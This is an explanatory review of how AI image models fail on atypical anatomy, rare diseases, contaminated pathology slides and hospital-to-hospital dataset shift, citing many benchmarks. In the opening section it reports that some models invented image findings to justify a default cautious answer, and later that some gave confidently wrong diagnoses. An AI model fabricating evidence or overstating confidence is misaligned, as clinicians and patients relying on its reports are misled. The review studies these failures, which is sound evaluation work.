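But the more cautious option was right for atypical anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. A program that always chose it, without seeing any image, would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, averaging 50%. GPT-5 averaged 56% and Llama 4 Maverick 49%. The models had not become better at recognising twins. The team read their reasoning and found that they tended to default to the cautious option, sometimes inventing findings to justify it.

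Caution can also do harm. Another question showed an ultrasound of a fetus's face early in pregnancy and offered two options: a routine later scan, or a referral for genetic counselling and possibly amniocentesis, in which a doctor takes fluid from the womb through a needle. The referral is right if the nasal bone is absent, but recommending it for every pregnancy would frighten many parents and lead some to have amniocentesis, which carries a small risk of miscarriage.

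A simpler question gave a similar result. When asked whether anything in the image was atypical, most models answered yes for most images, including the typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 99 of the 100 atypical images but named the actual variant in only 34% of those. Some of the "typical" images may contain other abnormalities, so some of the extra flags may be correct. Mayer and colleagues treat both experiments as preliminary. The clinical one has only 35 images in each half, and the answers depend heavily on the wording of the options.

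### Left and right on a flipped scan

Unusual anatomy is rare, which limits the size of any such test. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, got around this by making unusual images out of ordinary ones. They took 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans and flipped and rotated them at random. Segmentation software, which outlines organs, had already located each structure, so they could automatically generate questions such as whether the liver is to the right of the stomach. They instructed the model to answer from the image and not from anatomical knowledge. The correct answer is therefore the same whether a reversed heart means situs inversus or a flipped film, which avoids the ambiguity discussed earlier.

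Half the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score 50%. The four models, GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, all scored about 50%. They date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current models.

Wolf and colleagues also scored the left-right answers against where the organs lie in a standard body. GPT-4o's answers matched the image 50.6% of the time and standard anatomy 75.7% of the time. For Pixtral the figures were 50.8% and 57.4%, and the other two models stayed close to chance on both measures.

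The 75.7% could mean that GPT-4o answered from textbook anatomy, or that it took "right" to mean the patient's right, as radiologists do. On a standard CT slice, the patient's right is on the left of the picture.

A second experiment helps to separate poor extraction from an overweighted prior. Wolf and colleagues marked the two organs with letters, numbers or coloured dots. GPT-4o scored about 60% when the question gave both the organ names and the letters, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?", and over 85% when it gave only the letters. The slices and markers were of the same kind in both conditions, and the letters alone were enough to answer. GPT-4o could therefore extract the positions, and adding the organ names lowered its accuracy. Some of that loss may still come from reading "right" as the patient's right, despite the instruction. Even so, this is better evidence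 of an overweighted prior than anything in AdversarialAnatomyBench, where poor extraction remains a plausible explanation.

Pixtral improved in the same way, from 55% to 76% with coloured dots. Janus Pro and Llama 3.2 did poorly even at comparing two markers on a blank white background. They struggled with positions in general, so the test reveals little about how they handle anatomy.

Models also confuse left and right outside medicine. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (November 2026) tested 18 models on pictures of birds. Even when the models named the correct body part, they often placed it on the wrong side of the bird, and 17 of the 18 chose the correct side at or below the rate expected by chance. Stronger models made more mirror-image errors because they had stopped making cruder ones. The task resembles a radiologist's, since a bird facing the viewer has its left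 wing on the right of the picture.

A model's default answer can also come from a preference for a particular word rather than from knowledge of anatomy. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered "left" to 71% of left-right questions, although "left" was correct for 48%. On a chest X-ray, such a model would usually put the heart on the correct side without using the image.

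### The same failure with dogs, shoes and flags

The bias rate comes from research on everyday pictures. Vo and colleagues altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns for *Vision Language Models are Biased*, which is also the source of the extra-legged animals described earlier. They tested five models from the first half of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but their average accuracy fell to 17.05% on the altered ones, where 75.70% of their answers were the familiar but wrong one. Accuracy was 2% for animals with an extra leg.

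These pictures allow experiments that are hard to do with patients. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose by 21 points and the bias rate fell by 41. The background had apparently been helping the models recognise a familiar scene and give the usual count. The team also trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers, and it solved the leg-counting task with 95% accuracy. The encoders' output therefore contained the information about the extra leg, but a later stage of the model did not use it.

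The weaker result described earlier for atypical anatomy may mean that encoders represent a fused kidney less clearly than a fifth leg, or it may only reflect Mayer and colleagues' cruder method.

People also found some of the altered pictures difficult, and their accuracy under time pressure ranged from about 45% to 96%. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used clearer alterations and smaller counts in 554 pairs of pictures. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, while the average across 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%. In about 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual count for that object.

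*CounterCount*, first posted in May 2026 and revised in October, includes newer models than AdversarialAnatomyBench. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on ordinary pictures and 47.5% on altered ones. The best model, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, reached 64.6% on altered pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off, so these scores may understate the models' performance in normal use. But turning reasoning on added only 3.8 points in a separate comparison of four open models. A warning that counts might be unrealistic added 4.3 points across all 16 models, similar to the modest gains from warnings about anatomy.

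Increasing model size alone does not reliably improve results. Larger models usually did better in *CounterCount*, did no better on atypical anatomy in Mayer and colleagues' test, and did worse in two model families that Vo and colleagues examined.

In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when a picture had a part missing, such as a three-legged dog, but only 22–36% of the time when it had parts added. If the same holds for scans, a model would be more likely to overlook an absent kidney than an extra one. Overlooking an absent kidney is also the more dangerous mistake before an operation on the other kidney. No one has tested this directly on a large set of scans.

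In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models close-up crops and enlarged panels of the altered region of a picture. The answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 improved, but those of several open models changed little or got worse. Without this help, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original pictures and 46.7% on altered ones. The prompts first reminded the model of what is usually true, which made the task harder. One of the five categories used brain MRI, and for it the team replaced the tumour area with the same area from a different type of MRI image. No patient has a brain like that, but the altered images test whether a model detects a mismatch.

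### Newer models and whole scans

AdversarialAnatomyBench's latest results do not include GPT-6, the Claude 5 series, Gemini 3 or Gemini 4, but tests of related skills show considerable progress. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 28 September 2026) reports results for GPT-6 Astra and five other systems. On questions about positions in flat images, Astra scored 96.0 and people scored 95.8. On counting, Astra scored 82.7, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.5 and Claude Fable 5 at 69.6 but behind people at 94.0. On medical questions with images, Astra scored 86.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.3 and Claude Fable 5 79.7.

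None of these scores separates typical from atypical cases. The 55 benchmarks include the altered pictures from Vo and colleagues, but Rasheed and colleagues combined them with other tests.

The best evidence on late-2026 models comes from scans of abnormal hearts. *CHD-Bench* (Krishnan P, Vasu and colleagues, 2026) contains 247 CT and MRI scans, most of them from people with congenital heart disease, meaning heart defects present from birth. The defects include main arteries that leave the wrong chambers and left and right ventricles that have switched places. The models received each whole scan in standard viewing software and could take up to 75 actions per patient to scroll, rotate, measure and zoom. They then had to mark each defect on a list as present or absent.

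The main score, F1, combines the share of real defects that a model finds with the share of its reported defects that are real. It runs from 0 to 1, and rare and common defects count equally. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 0.56 over the three groups of patients, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each averaged 0.49. The best of four specialised medical vision-language models, MedGemma 27B, scored 0.11, though it worked from fixed images and could not use the viewing software. On one set of 110 CT scans, Argon found 72% of the defects, averaged over defect types. Clinicians reading the same set found 91%.

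When Krishnan P and colleagues gave Argon a fixed set of slices and 3D views instead of letting it explore the scan, its average score fell from 0.56 to 0.45, and the share of abnormal hearts it called normal rose from 7% to 16%. The fixed set contained more images than Argon chose for itself, so the benefit of exploring came from following up on what it found. The single slices in AdversarialAnatomyBench may therefore understate what a current model could do with a full scan.

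However, *CHD-Bench* has no matched typical images and no bias rate, and its prompt lists the defects to look for. That resembles the reversed expectation more than ordinary use, in which nobody tells the model that the heart may be abnormal. Over-reporting was common. In the hospital's own group of 86 patients, only 38% of the defects Argon reported matched the labels, again averaged over defect types. Some of those errors are debatable, because one heart defect often includes another and the labels may list only the broader one. But Argon's median stated confidence was 95% on the defects it reported wrongly.

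On rare defects, those with fewer than ten cases in a group, Argon averaged 0.53 and the other two leading models 0.43, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for common defects. Coloured outlines of the heart's chambers hardly changed the overall score, but they helped Argon identify swapped ventricles, which it did in 8 of 10 patients with the outlines and 3 of 10 without. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, left defects out of its final diagnosis that it had mentioned while examining the scan. These made up 64% of the defects it missed.

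## Controlled tests: rare diseases and unfamiliar tissue

Horseshoe kidneys and extra fingers are rare, but textbooks describe them, and a large model will have trained on many such descriptions. But for some diseases, the training data contain few or no examples. Pathology slides pose another difficulty because they may contain tissue from a different organ or even a different patient.

### From slide to answer

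A scanned slide can hold billions of pixels, too many for a model to process at once, so most slide models work in stages. Software cuts the image into small square tiles and discards those that show bare glass. A network called an encoder turns each tile into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises how the tile looks. A second network gives each tile a weight, known as its attention, and the weights add up to 1. The model then takes the weighted average of the vectors, and a final network turns that average into an answer such as "cancer" or "no cancer".

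Averaging can hide a rare pattern. Suppose a slide has 10,000 tiles and 20 of them show an unusual tumour. With equal weights, the tumour tiles contribute 0.2% of the average, and the final network receives almost the same vector as it would for healthy tissue. If each tumour tile had 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the tumour's share would be 17%.

The model learns these weights during training, usually from one label per slide that doesn't mark where the tumour is. Thousands of slides of a common cancer are enough for it to learn which tiles matter. With five slides of a rare cancer, or none, it may give the crucial tiles no more weight than the rest. The tumour can then have almost no effect on the average, even if the encoder represented it well.

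### Tissue from another patient

The weights also create the opposite problem. Because they add up to 1, giving weight to an irrelevant tile leaves less for the patient's own tissue. A fragment of tissue can travel from one patient's sample to another's on a poorly cleaned tool or in a shared water bath. Surveys have found stray tissue on up to 3% of slides, with an average size of 1 square millimetre.

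In *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (2023), Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues tested how contaminating tissue affects four models that analyze pathology slides. Three analyzed placentas: one detected diseased arteries, one estimated the length of the pregnancy, and one classified lesions. The fourth detected cancer in prostate needle biopsies. The team added random tiles to patients' slides, taken from one slide each of bladder, blood, colon, fallopian tube, placenta, prostate, skin, small bowel and umbilical cord. They left the patients' own tiles unchanged, so the slides still contained everything needed for the right answer.

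| Model and measure | Tissue added per 100 patient tiles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased arteries, balanced accuracy | 1 tile of prostate | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Length of pregnancy, average error | 10 tiles of bladder | 1.66 weeks | 3.36 weeks |
| Placental lesions, slides wrongly classed as clots | 20 tiles of blood | 4 | about 27 |
| Prostate cancer, false positive rate | 10 tiles of bladder | 6% | 16% |
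| Prostate cancer, false positive rate | 100 tiles of bladder | 6% | 63% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The artery model's score fell almost to 0.5 with 10 prostate tiles per 100. Small bowel, fallopian tube and bladder caused false positives, while blood, umbilical cord and prostate caused the model to miss disease, so no single adjustment to the alert threshold could correct both kinds of error.

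Some standard measures barely changed even when the errors were large. With 30 tiles of bladder per 100, the average error in the length of pregnancy reached 6.87 weeks, yet R², a measure of how well the estimates track the true values, fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. The extra tissue shifted every estimate by a similar amount, which left the order of the patients nearly intact. The AUC depends only on that order, so it can hide the same kind of error.

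Stray tiles often received more attention than the patient's own. The pregnancy model gave an average prostate tile twice the weight of an average placenta tile. With 10 stray tiles for every 100 of the patient's own, the stray tiles would be 9% of the total but receive 17% of the weight. High attention did not always lead to error. In the same model, umbilical cord tiles received a lot of attention but barely changed the estimates.

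To test a worst case, the team took the ten bladder tiles that received the most attention from the prostate model and added them to every biopsy. The false positive rate rose to 97%, although the ten tiles covered only 0.033 square millimetres, about a thirtieth of the area of the average stray fragment. The bladder slide came from a low-grade tumour, so the model may have been responding to real tumour cells, but it would still be wrong about the patient, who does not have prostate cancer.

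Pathologists train extensively to spot stray tissue, according to Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, ‘mistakes can happen’* (2024). They examine one field of view at a time and can disregard a fragment that does not belong, whereas a slide model averages it in. But Irmakci and colleagues did not ask pathologists to read the altered slides. They argue that pathologists do better, citing the training curriculum and a review of 276 malpractice claims, one of which involved a stray fragment. The malpractice review is weak evidence because few errors lead to lawsuits.

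Stray tissue has a known frequency, unlike most of the rarities in this field. A laboratory that produces a million slides a year, as Northwestern's does, should expect about 30,000 with a stray fragment. In an earlier survey, reviewers judged that 0.4% of fragments carried a high risk of misdiagnosis, which would be about 120 of those slides. That figure applies to human readers, and models may misread slides because of fragments that a pathologist would ignore. Laboratories also routinely put some extra tissue on slides. Loose blood often arrives with a placenta and can make up a third of the tissue on the slide, well above the share that misled the lesion model.

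The percentages are dated. The encoders had trained on everyday photographs, and newer ones trained on tissue from many organs may separate bladder from prostate much better. But a better encoder might not fix the attention weights if the rest of the model still trained only on prostate biopsies.

Filtering out unfamiliar tissue beforehand is also difficult. A rare tumour is unfamiliar too, and a crude filter would discard it along with the floaters. Irmakci and colleagues argue that a filter able to tell the two apart would have to recognise so many tissues and diseases that it would make the single-purpose model unnecessary. As with a reversed heart on a chest film, the right response depends on whether the oddity belongs to the patient.

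### Answers that do not depend on the slide

Vision-language models for pathology have a more basic problem, which is that many seem not to use the image. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 129 slides to test 17 models on the spread of cancer to lymph nodes. Each model answered the same question with a blank image, with the whole slide, and with only the region that human experts had marked as the lesion. Accuracy should have risen at each step if the models were using the tissue, but most of them gave the same answer all three times.

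Such a model can still get a respectable score, because the text of a question often makes one answer more likely. Zhang and colleagues built a test of 148,654 multiple-choice questions about slides from 32 types of cancer, and a language model that received no images got 41% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Zhang and colleagues do not count this as cheating, since pathologists also start from how common each diagnosis is.

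To separate the influence of the question from that of the slide, the team removed every question that three general models, by vote, answered correctly without the slide. This left 13,717 of the 28,923 test questions. A stricter filter kept only the 2,501 questions that all seven models in a second group got wrong without the slide. On such questions the learned prior leads to the wrong answer, much as it does for a patient with atypical anatomy.

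Their remedy trains the model on pairs of real slides. Both slides in a pair show the same type of cancer and come from the same hospital or other source, but one patient's report records a finding, such as dead tissue within the tumour, and the other's records its absence. Training rewards the model for giving "present" a higher probability on the first slide than on the second. A general preference for "present" raises both probabilities equally and does not increase the reward, so the model can improve only by using something that differs between the slides.

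By the team's measure, the new model gained 15.29% from the evidence in the slides, compared with 2.81% for the best published model. On two outside collections, it answered 57.6% and 59.0% of questions correctly, which was better than every other model tested but still wrong about two times in five. The method also needs many slides with and without each finding, and too few exist for rare tumours.

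### Rare tumours and a handful of examples

One response to that shortage is to adapt an encoder already trained on a large amount of tissue, using a few labelled examples. *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* (2025) tests one such method, PathPT, on rare adult and childhood cancers. The childhood tests cover tumours of the kidney (five subtypes), liver (four), brain (three) and nervous tissue outside the brain (three). With five examples per subtype, PathPT beat the competing methods on 5 of 6 benchmarks with one encoder and on 10 of 11 with another.

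That is good evidence that the method makes better use of a few slides than competing methods do. But it could outperform them in nearly every comparison and still make too many mistakes to be used for diagnosis.

Subtyping is also easier than a pathologist's routine work. The model gets a slide already known to show, say, a childhood liver tumour, and chooses from a short list. Without that list, a model built for common cancers may mislabel a rare cancer as the common one it most resembles. The same problem occurs within common cancers. The breast cancer test in the same paper has two subtypes, although pathologists recognise many more, some of them very uncommon. Like the kidney classifier with no option for a horseshoe kidney, a two-class model has to put every other subtype into one of its classes.

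### Rare diseases on brain MRI

In 2025, Bercea and colleagues published NOVA, a benchmark designed to test AI models on rare diseases. It contains 906 brain MRI cases from a teaching library, covering 281 rare conditions. A model has to describe the image, mark the abnormal area and name the disease.

*Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink* (2026) compares models' performance on NOVA and on a more ordinary set that includes strokes and brain tumours. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large general model, located 55% of the abnormal areas in the ordinary set and 37% in NOVA. Of the boxes it drew to mark abnormalities, 68% were correct on the ordinary set and 43% on NOVA. A weaker model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, scored under 10% on both sets. The sets also differ in source, lesion size and lesion type, so rarity may not explain all of the larger model's drop.

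*GAZE* (Alim, Alim and Chalcroft, 2026) gave general models tools like a radiologist's, including viewer controls for inspecting the image and a search of the medical literature. From the image alone, the system's first choice was the correct disease in 34.9% of cases. This is far above chance for 281 conditions, but a patient would want much higher accuracy.

They also compared the rarest conditions in NOVA (three cases or fewer) with more common ones (at least ten). A model found the lesion if the overlap between its box and the reference box was more than 30% of the area they covered together. This is lenient, since a box of the right size that covers only half the lesion would pass. Without tools, the success rate was 17% for the rarest conditions and 25% for the more common ones. With tools, it was 58% and 68%.

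Alim and colleagues conclude that tools help disproportionately with rare disease. This is true in relative terms, since the rate more than tripled for the rarest group and less than tripled for the other. But the rarest group gained slightly fewer percentage points (41 against 43), and the gap between the groups grew from 8 points to 10. Tools made the model much better at finding lesions in general, but it still did worse on rare conditions. The benefit also depended on the model using the tools. Gemini 3 Flash made about 12 tool calls per case and improved a lot, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash used tools in 8% of cases and showed no significant benefit.

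NOVA averages about three cases per disease, a mix that no clinic sees, so a model's error rate on it is not the error rate a hospital would see. If 1 brain MRI patient in 200 had a condition of this kind (an invented figure), a model that named the wrong disease in 65% of such cases would misdiagnose about 3 in every 1,000 patients because of these conditions. At 1 in 2,000, it would misdiagnose about 3 in 10,000. The benchmark can measure how often a model names the wrong disease, but only records from ordinary clinics could show how common these conditions are among patients.

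### Chest findings that nobody labelled

The chest X-ray contest that Dong and colleagues describe had a second task, which was to detect six findings that the models had received no labelled examples of. The leading teams used models that turn images and text into vectors that can be compared with each other. To look for a goitre (an enlarged thyroid), such a model compares the X-ray's vector with the vector for a phrase describing a goitre, and a close match counts as evidence that the patient has one.

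The winning team's average precision was 0.43, against 0.59 for the best team on the 30 labelled findings. Scores varied enormously between findings. A random ranking would have an average precision about equal to the share of films that show the finding, so each result needs its own baseline.

| Finding | Films showing it, of 384 | Random ranking | Winning team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 273 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
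| Bulla (large air pocket in the lung) | 36 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Goitre | 36 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 25 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Osteopenia (low bone density) | 14 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Infarction (tissue death from lost blood supply) | 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Scoliosis has the highest score, but the results for bullae and goitres are more impressive. Most of the films showed scoliosis, whereas the model ranked films for bullae and goitres far better than chance with only a description to go on. Without scoliosis, the average score falls to 0.34. Good ranking again did not produce usable alerts. The winning model's AUC was 0.81, but its average sensitivity at a fixed threshold was 0.10.

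The winning model had no labelled examples of these findings, but it had earlier trained on a large collection of chest X-rays with written reports, some of which probably mentioned curved spines and goitres. A disease that appeared in neither the images nor the text would be harder to identify. Every film in this task showed at least one of the six findings, so the scores do not measure how often the models would raise a false alarm on a healthy patient.

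Even the reference answers are uncertain for findings like these. Two radiologists independently reviewed 159 candidate films for the external part of the test set and disagreed on 53, which a third radiologist then decided.

The first task, on labelled findings, offers encouraging evidence that a task-specific model can learn unusual anatomy if the variant looks distinctive and somebody has labelled it. One of the 30 labels was azygos lobe, a harmless variant in which a vein cuts through the top of the right lung and leaves a thin curved line on the film. Three of the six leading teams scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on it, but two others scored below 0.02, which suggests there were very few positive films. On masses, a far more important finding, no team scored above 0.13.

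### Cases that are hard for radiologists

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists, trainees and AI models on 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI images, each with one definite diagnosis that an expert could make from the image. Radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

Three months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases, above the trainees' overall score of 45%. The model's lead is less certain than the title suggests, because the original paper also gives the trainees' scores by type of scan, and these are all higher than 45%. They scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, an average of 56%, which would put the trainees ahead.

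The same laboratory has since released a 200-case version in which readers rate their confidence in each diagnosis and can answer "I don't know". A fully confident correct answer earns 10 points, a fully confident wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum score is 2,000. A reader who answered every case with full confidence and got 70% right would score 800, while one who got 60% right with full confidence and answered "I don't know" to the rest would score 1,200.

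Radiologists scored 988.7 on this scale, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on plain accuracy. So by 2026 the best general models could diagnose hard cases nearly as often as radiologists, but were worse at recognising when they were likely to be wrong. Open-weight and specialised medical models were further behind and tended to attempt almost every case. The leading models in this comparison predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so current models probably do better.

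A hard case is not necessarily atypical, since a common disease can be difficult to see and a rare one can be obvious to anyone who knows it. Cases chosen for having a clear diagnosis also leave out healthy patients. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes them in mock exams modeled on the UK's specialist examination for radiologists. In one format, roughly half the X-rays are normal, so a model that reports disease everywhere will fail. No general-purpose model or version of MedGemma passed any of the 70 exam sheets. Over-reporting cannot fully explain this, because the same models also failed all 16 sheets in a second format, which contains only abnormal X-rays. The report comes from the developer of a competing radiology model, who has an interest in the result. Even so, near-expert accuracy on 200 selected cases does not guarantee a pass on an exam of plain X-rays.

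## Dataset shift studies: what happens when a model changes hospital

Researchers picked the images in the benchmarks described so far, but a hospital runs its software on whoever comes in, with its own scanners and reporting habits. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers measure its effect through external validation, testing the model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. They compare the result with the model's score on patients from the original hospitals who were left out of training.

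### What can change between hospitals

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts dataset shifts by what has changed. It treats a scan, X, as an imperfect record of the patient's anatomy, Z, and considers how both relate to the label, Y, such as a diagnosis. The things that can change include P(Y), which is how often each label occurs, and P(X given Z), which is how likely a given anatomy is to produce a given image.

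| Type of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The patients' anatomy, P(Z) | A model trained on the brains of older people meets younger ones, whose brains differ in size |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is, P(Y) | Half the training films show disease, but only a quarter of the clinic's films do |
| Manifestation | What the disease does to the body, P(Z given Y) | Tuberculosis often looks different on a chest film when the patient has advanced HIV |
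| Acquisition | How the machine records the body, P(X given Z) | A model trained on high-resolution research MRI runs on a weaker clinical scanner |
| Annotation | How people label the same image, P(Y given X) | Two hospitals use different grading scales |

The remedy depends on what has changed. If only the frequency of the disease has changed, and the hospital knows the new frequency, it can correct the model's predictions with Bayes' rule. If the scanners differ, developers can standardise the resolution and brightness of the images. If the labelling differs, people may have to relabel the data. If the disease itself looks different, Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for this without strong assumptions about how it differs.

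A model that has learned the right relation between image and label can apply it to a different mix of patients, but only if the training data included their kinds of anatomy. Castro and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees performance on variation missing from that data. If no training scan showed a horseshoe kidney, the model may fail on a patient who has one, even at the hospital that supplied the scans.

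None of the five types quite covers the arrival of a new disease, such as COVID-19 in 2020, which adds a diagnosis that no existing list included.

### How much accuracy models lose

The best-known count is now dated, since it covers papers from January 2015 to April 2021. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external performance for 86 algorithms and found that 70 of them (81%) did worse on outside data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No study characteristic was associated with the size of the drop.

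Another review of that period, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average loss of 6% across 77 comparisons, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

A good external result can also mean that the outside images were easy. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson quotes an example from the review by Yu and colleagues, in which a public set of breast ultrasound images contained very straightforward cases.

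A newer review reports smaller losses but draws on far less evidence. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies from January 2022 to June 2025 with both internal and external results, and only six qualified. The median loss in AUC was about 0.03. Four of the six gave sensitivity and specificity for both internal and external tests, and the table lists the internal results first. The AUCs for neck fractures come from *SpineMAE*, a paper on a competing model.

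| Task | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or neither, chest CT | 0.91, 0.90 | 87.9%, 83.4% | 87.2%, 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 0.95, 0.91 | 96%, 95% | 68%, 67% |
| Disease of the nasopharynx, MRI | 0.92, 0.88 | 79.5%, 74.3% | 91%, 92.8% |
| Neck fractures, CT | 0.95, 0.85 | 85%, 86% | 94%, 70% |

In Suleman and colleagues' own figures, sensitivity fell in three of the four studies, while specificity rose in two. This hardly supports their conclusion that specificity suffers most, with losses of up to 24 percentage points. The 24-point loss comes from the neck fracture study alone. Its external test had only 50 patients without a fracture, so the 70% specificity has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

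Even so, a fall from 94% to 70% is too large to be explained by chance. The outside patients were older people with injuries, and Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in anatomy or poorer scans made the model perform worse. Older necks often have worn joints and bony spurs, which are normal for the patient's age but may be uncommon in the training data.

The unchanged sensitivity is only partly reassuring, because a patient counts as found if the model flags any vertebra in the neck. When the same study scored each vertebra separately, sensitivity on the outside scans was 58.3%, according to *SpineMAE*. The model could flag the right patient while missing a broken vertebra or marking the wrong one.

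### A chest X-ray model in a Vietnamese hospital

In the last two months of 2020, Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam connected its image archive to a chest X-ray model trained only on films from elsewhere. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) compared the model's output with the radiologists' reports on 6,285 examinations.

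Their main measure was F1, which, as in *CHD-Bench*, penalises both missed findings and false alarms. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN) / 2)

The model's F1 score fell from 0.831 on the developers' validation films to 0.653 at the hospital. Its sensitivity there was 68.6% and its specificity 83.9%, so it missed about 550 of the 1,756 abnormal examinations and flagged about 730 of the 4,529 normal ones.

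Part of the fall in F1 came from the lower share of abnormal films at the hospital, rather than from the model reading films less accurately. In the training data, 48.4% of films were abnormal, compared with 27.9% at the hospital. When fewer films are abnormal, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity produces fewer true alerts and more false ones. With the sensitivity and specificity measured at the hospital, the model's F1 would have been about 0.74 if 48.4% of the films had been abnormal. If the validation films had the same mix as the training films, the lower share of abnormal films explains about half of the drop.

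The hospital data differed from the training data in several other ways. The training films came from two types of X-ray equipment, while the hospital's came from one. Radiologists had labelled the training films from the images, using a fixed list of findings. The hospital labels came from a simple rule that searched each written report for standard phrases and counted the examination as abnormal unless it found a normal phrase for all four regions of the chest. The radiologists who wrote those reports may also have had clinical information that the model lacked.

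Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the reports for many of the missed films described broken ribs or collarbones. Only 0.46% of the training examples were labeled with these fractures. The team doesn't say how many fractures the model missed, so their rarity in training is a plausible but unproven explanation. Broken ribs are common injuries shown in any textbook, and were atypical only of this model's training data.

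The system's design probably made this worse. It included a second model that drew boxes around 17 kinds of abnormality. On the developers' own films, this model scored above its average on rib and collarbone fractures. But the system sent it a film only if the first model rated the film more than 50% likely to be abnormal. So when the first model missed a fracture, the second model, which had been trained to detect fractures, never received the film.

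Correcting for disease frequency would not have helped these patients. Suppose the first model gave a film with a broken rib a 60% probability of being abnormal. Using Bayes' rule to adjust the disease frequency from 48.4% to 27.9% lowers this to 38%, below the threshold. The correction would prevent false alarms for many healthy patients, but more fractures would be missed.

Labelling may cause larger losses than it did in Vietnam. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that first classifies the edge of a breast mass, for example as smooth or spiky, and then uses that classification to predict cancer. A single radiologist had labelled the edges in the training data. The AUC for edges was 0.95 at the original hospital but 0.63 and 0.70 on two outside collections with other annotators. The AUC for cancer,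 which a biopsy had confirmed or ruled out, fell less, by an average of 0.12 across the models tested. This suggests that the annotators disagreed about edges, although scanners and patients also differed, and the test at the original hospital had only 78 images.

### One threshold on three mammography machines

A different machine can change a model's output even when the patients are similar. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The product gives each mammogram a score of up to 100. The team simulated recalling every woman with a score of 23 or more for further tests, then repeated the simulation with a separate threshold for each machine.

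| Machine | Recalled, shared threshold | Sensitivity | Recalled, own threshold | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% |

With the shared threshold, the model's recall rate was almost five times as high on the Siemens machine as on the Philips one. Differences between the women screened probably don't explain this, since the radiologists recalled between 2.8% and 3.7% on every machine. The difference in scores also remained after the team adjusted for age, breast density, family history and previous surgery. According to an executive at the vendor, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Screen-detected cancers had a median score of about 75 on the Siemens and GE machines and 28 on the Philips.

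Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine caught four of the 12 cancers that the product had missed. Catching all 12 would have caused many more false alarms, because too many cancers scored no higher than healthy breasts. The lower threshold gave a sensitivity of 77.1%, but the Philips sample included only 35 cancers, so the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Blum and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to test them, which makes the results look better than they should. They conclude that programmes may have to withdraw AI from some machines.

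A software update on a mammography machine can have a similar effect, because it may change how the machine turns the detector's signal into a picture. A hospital can therefore run into dataset shift without buying a new scanner or changing the AI.

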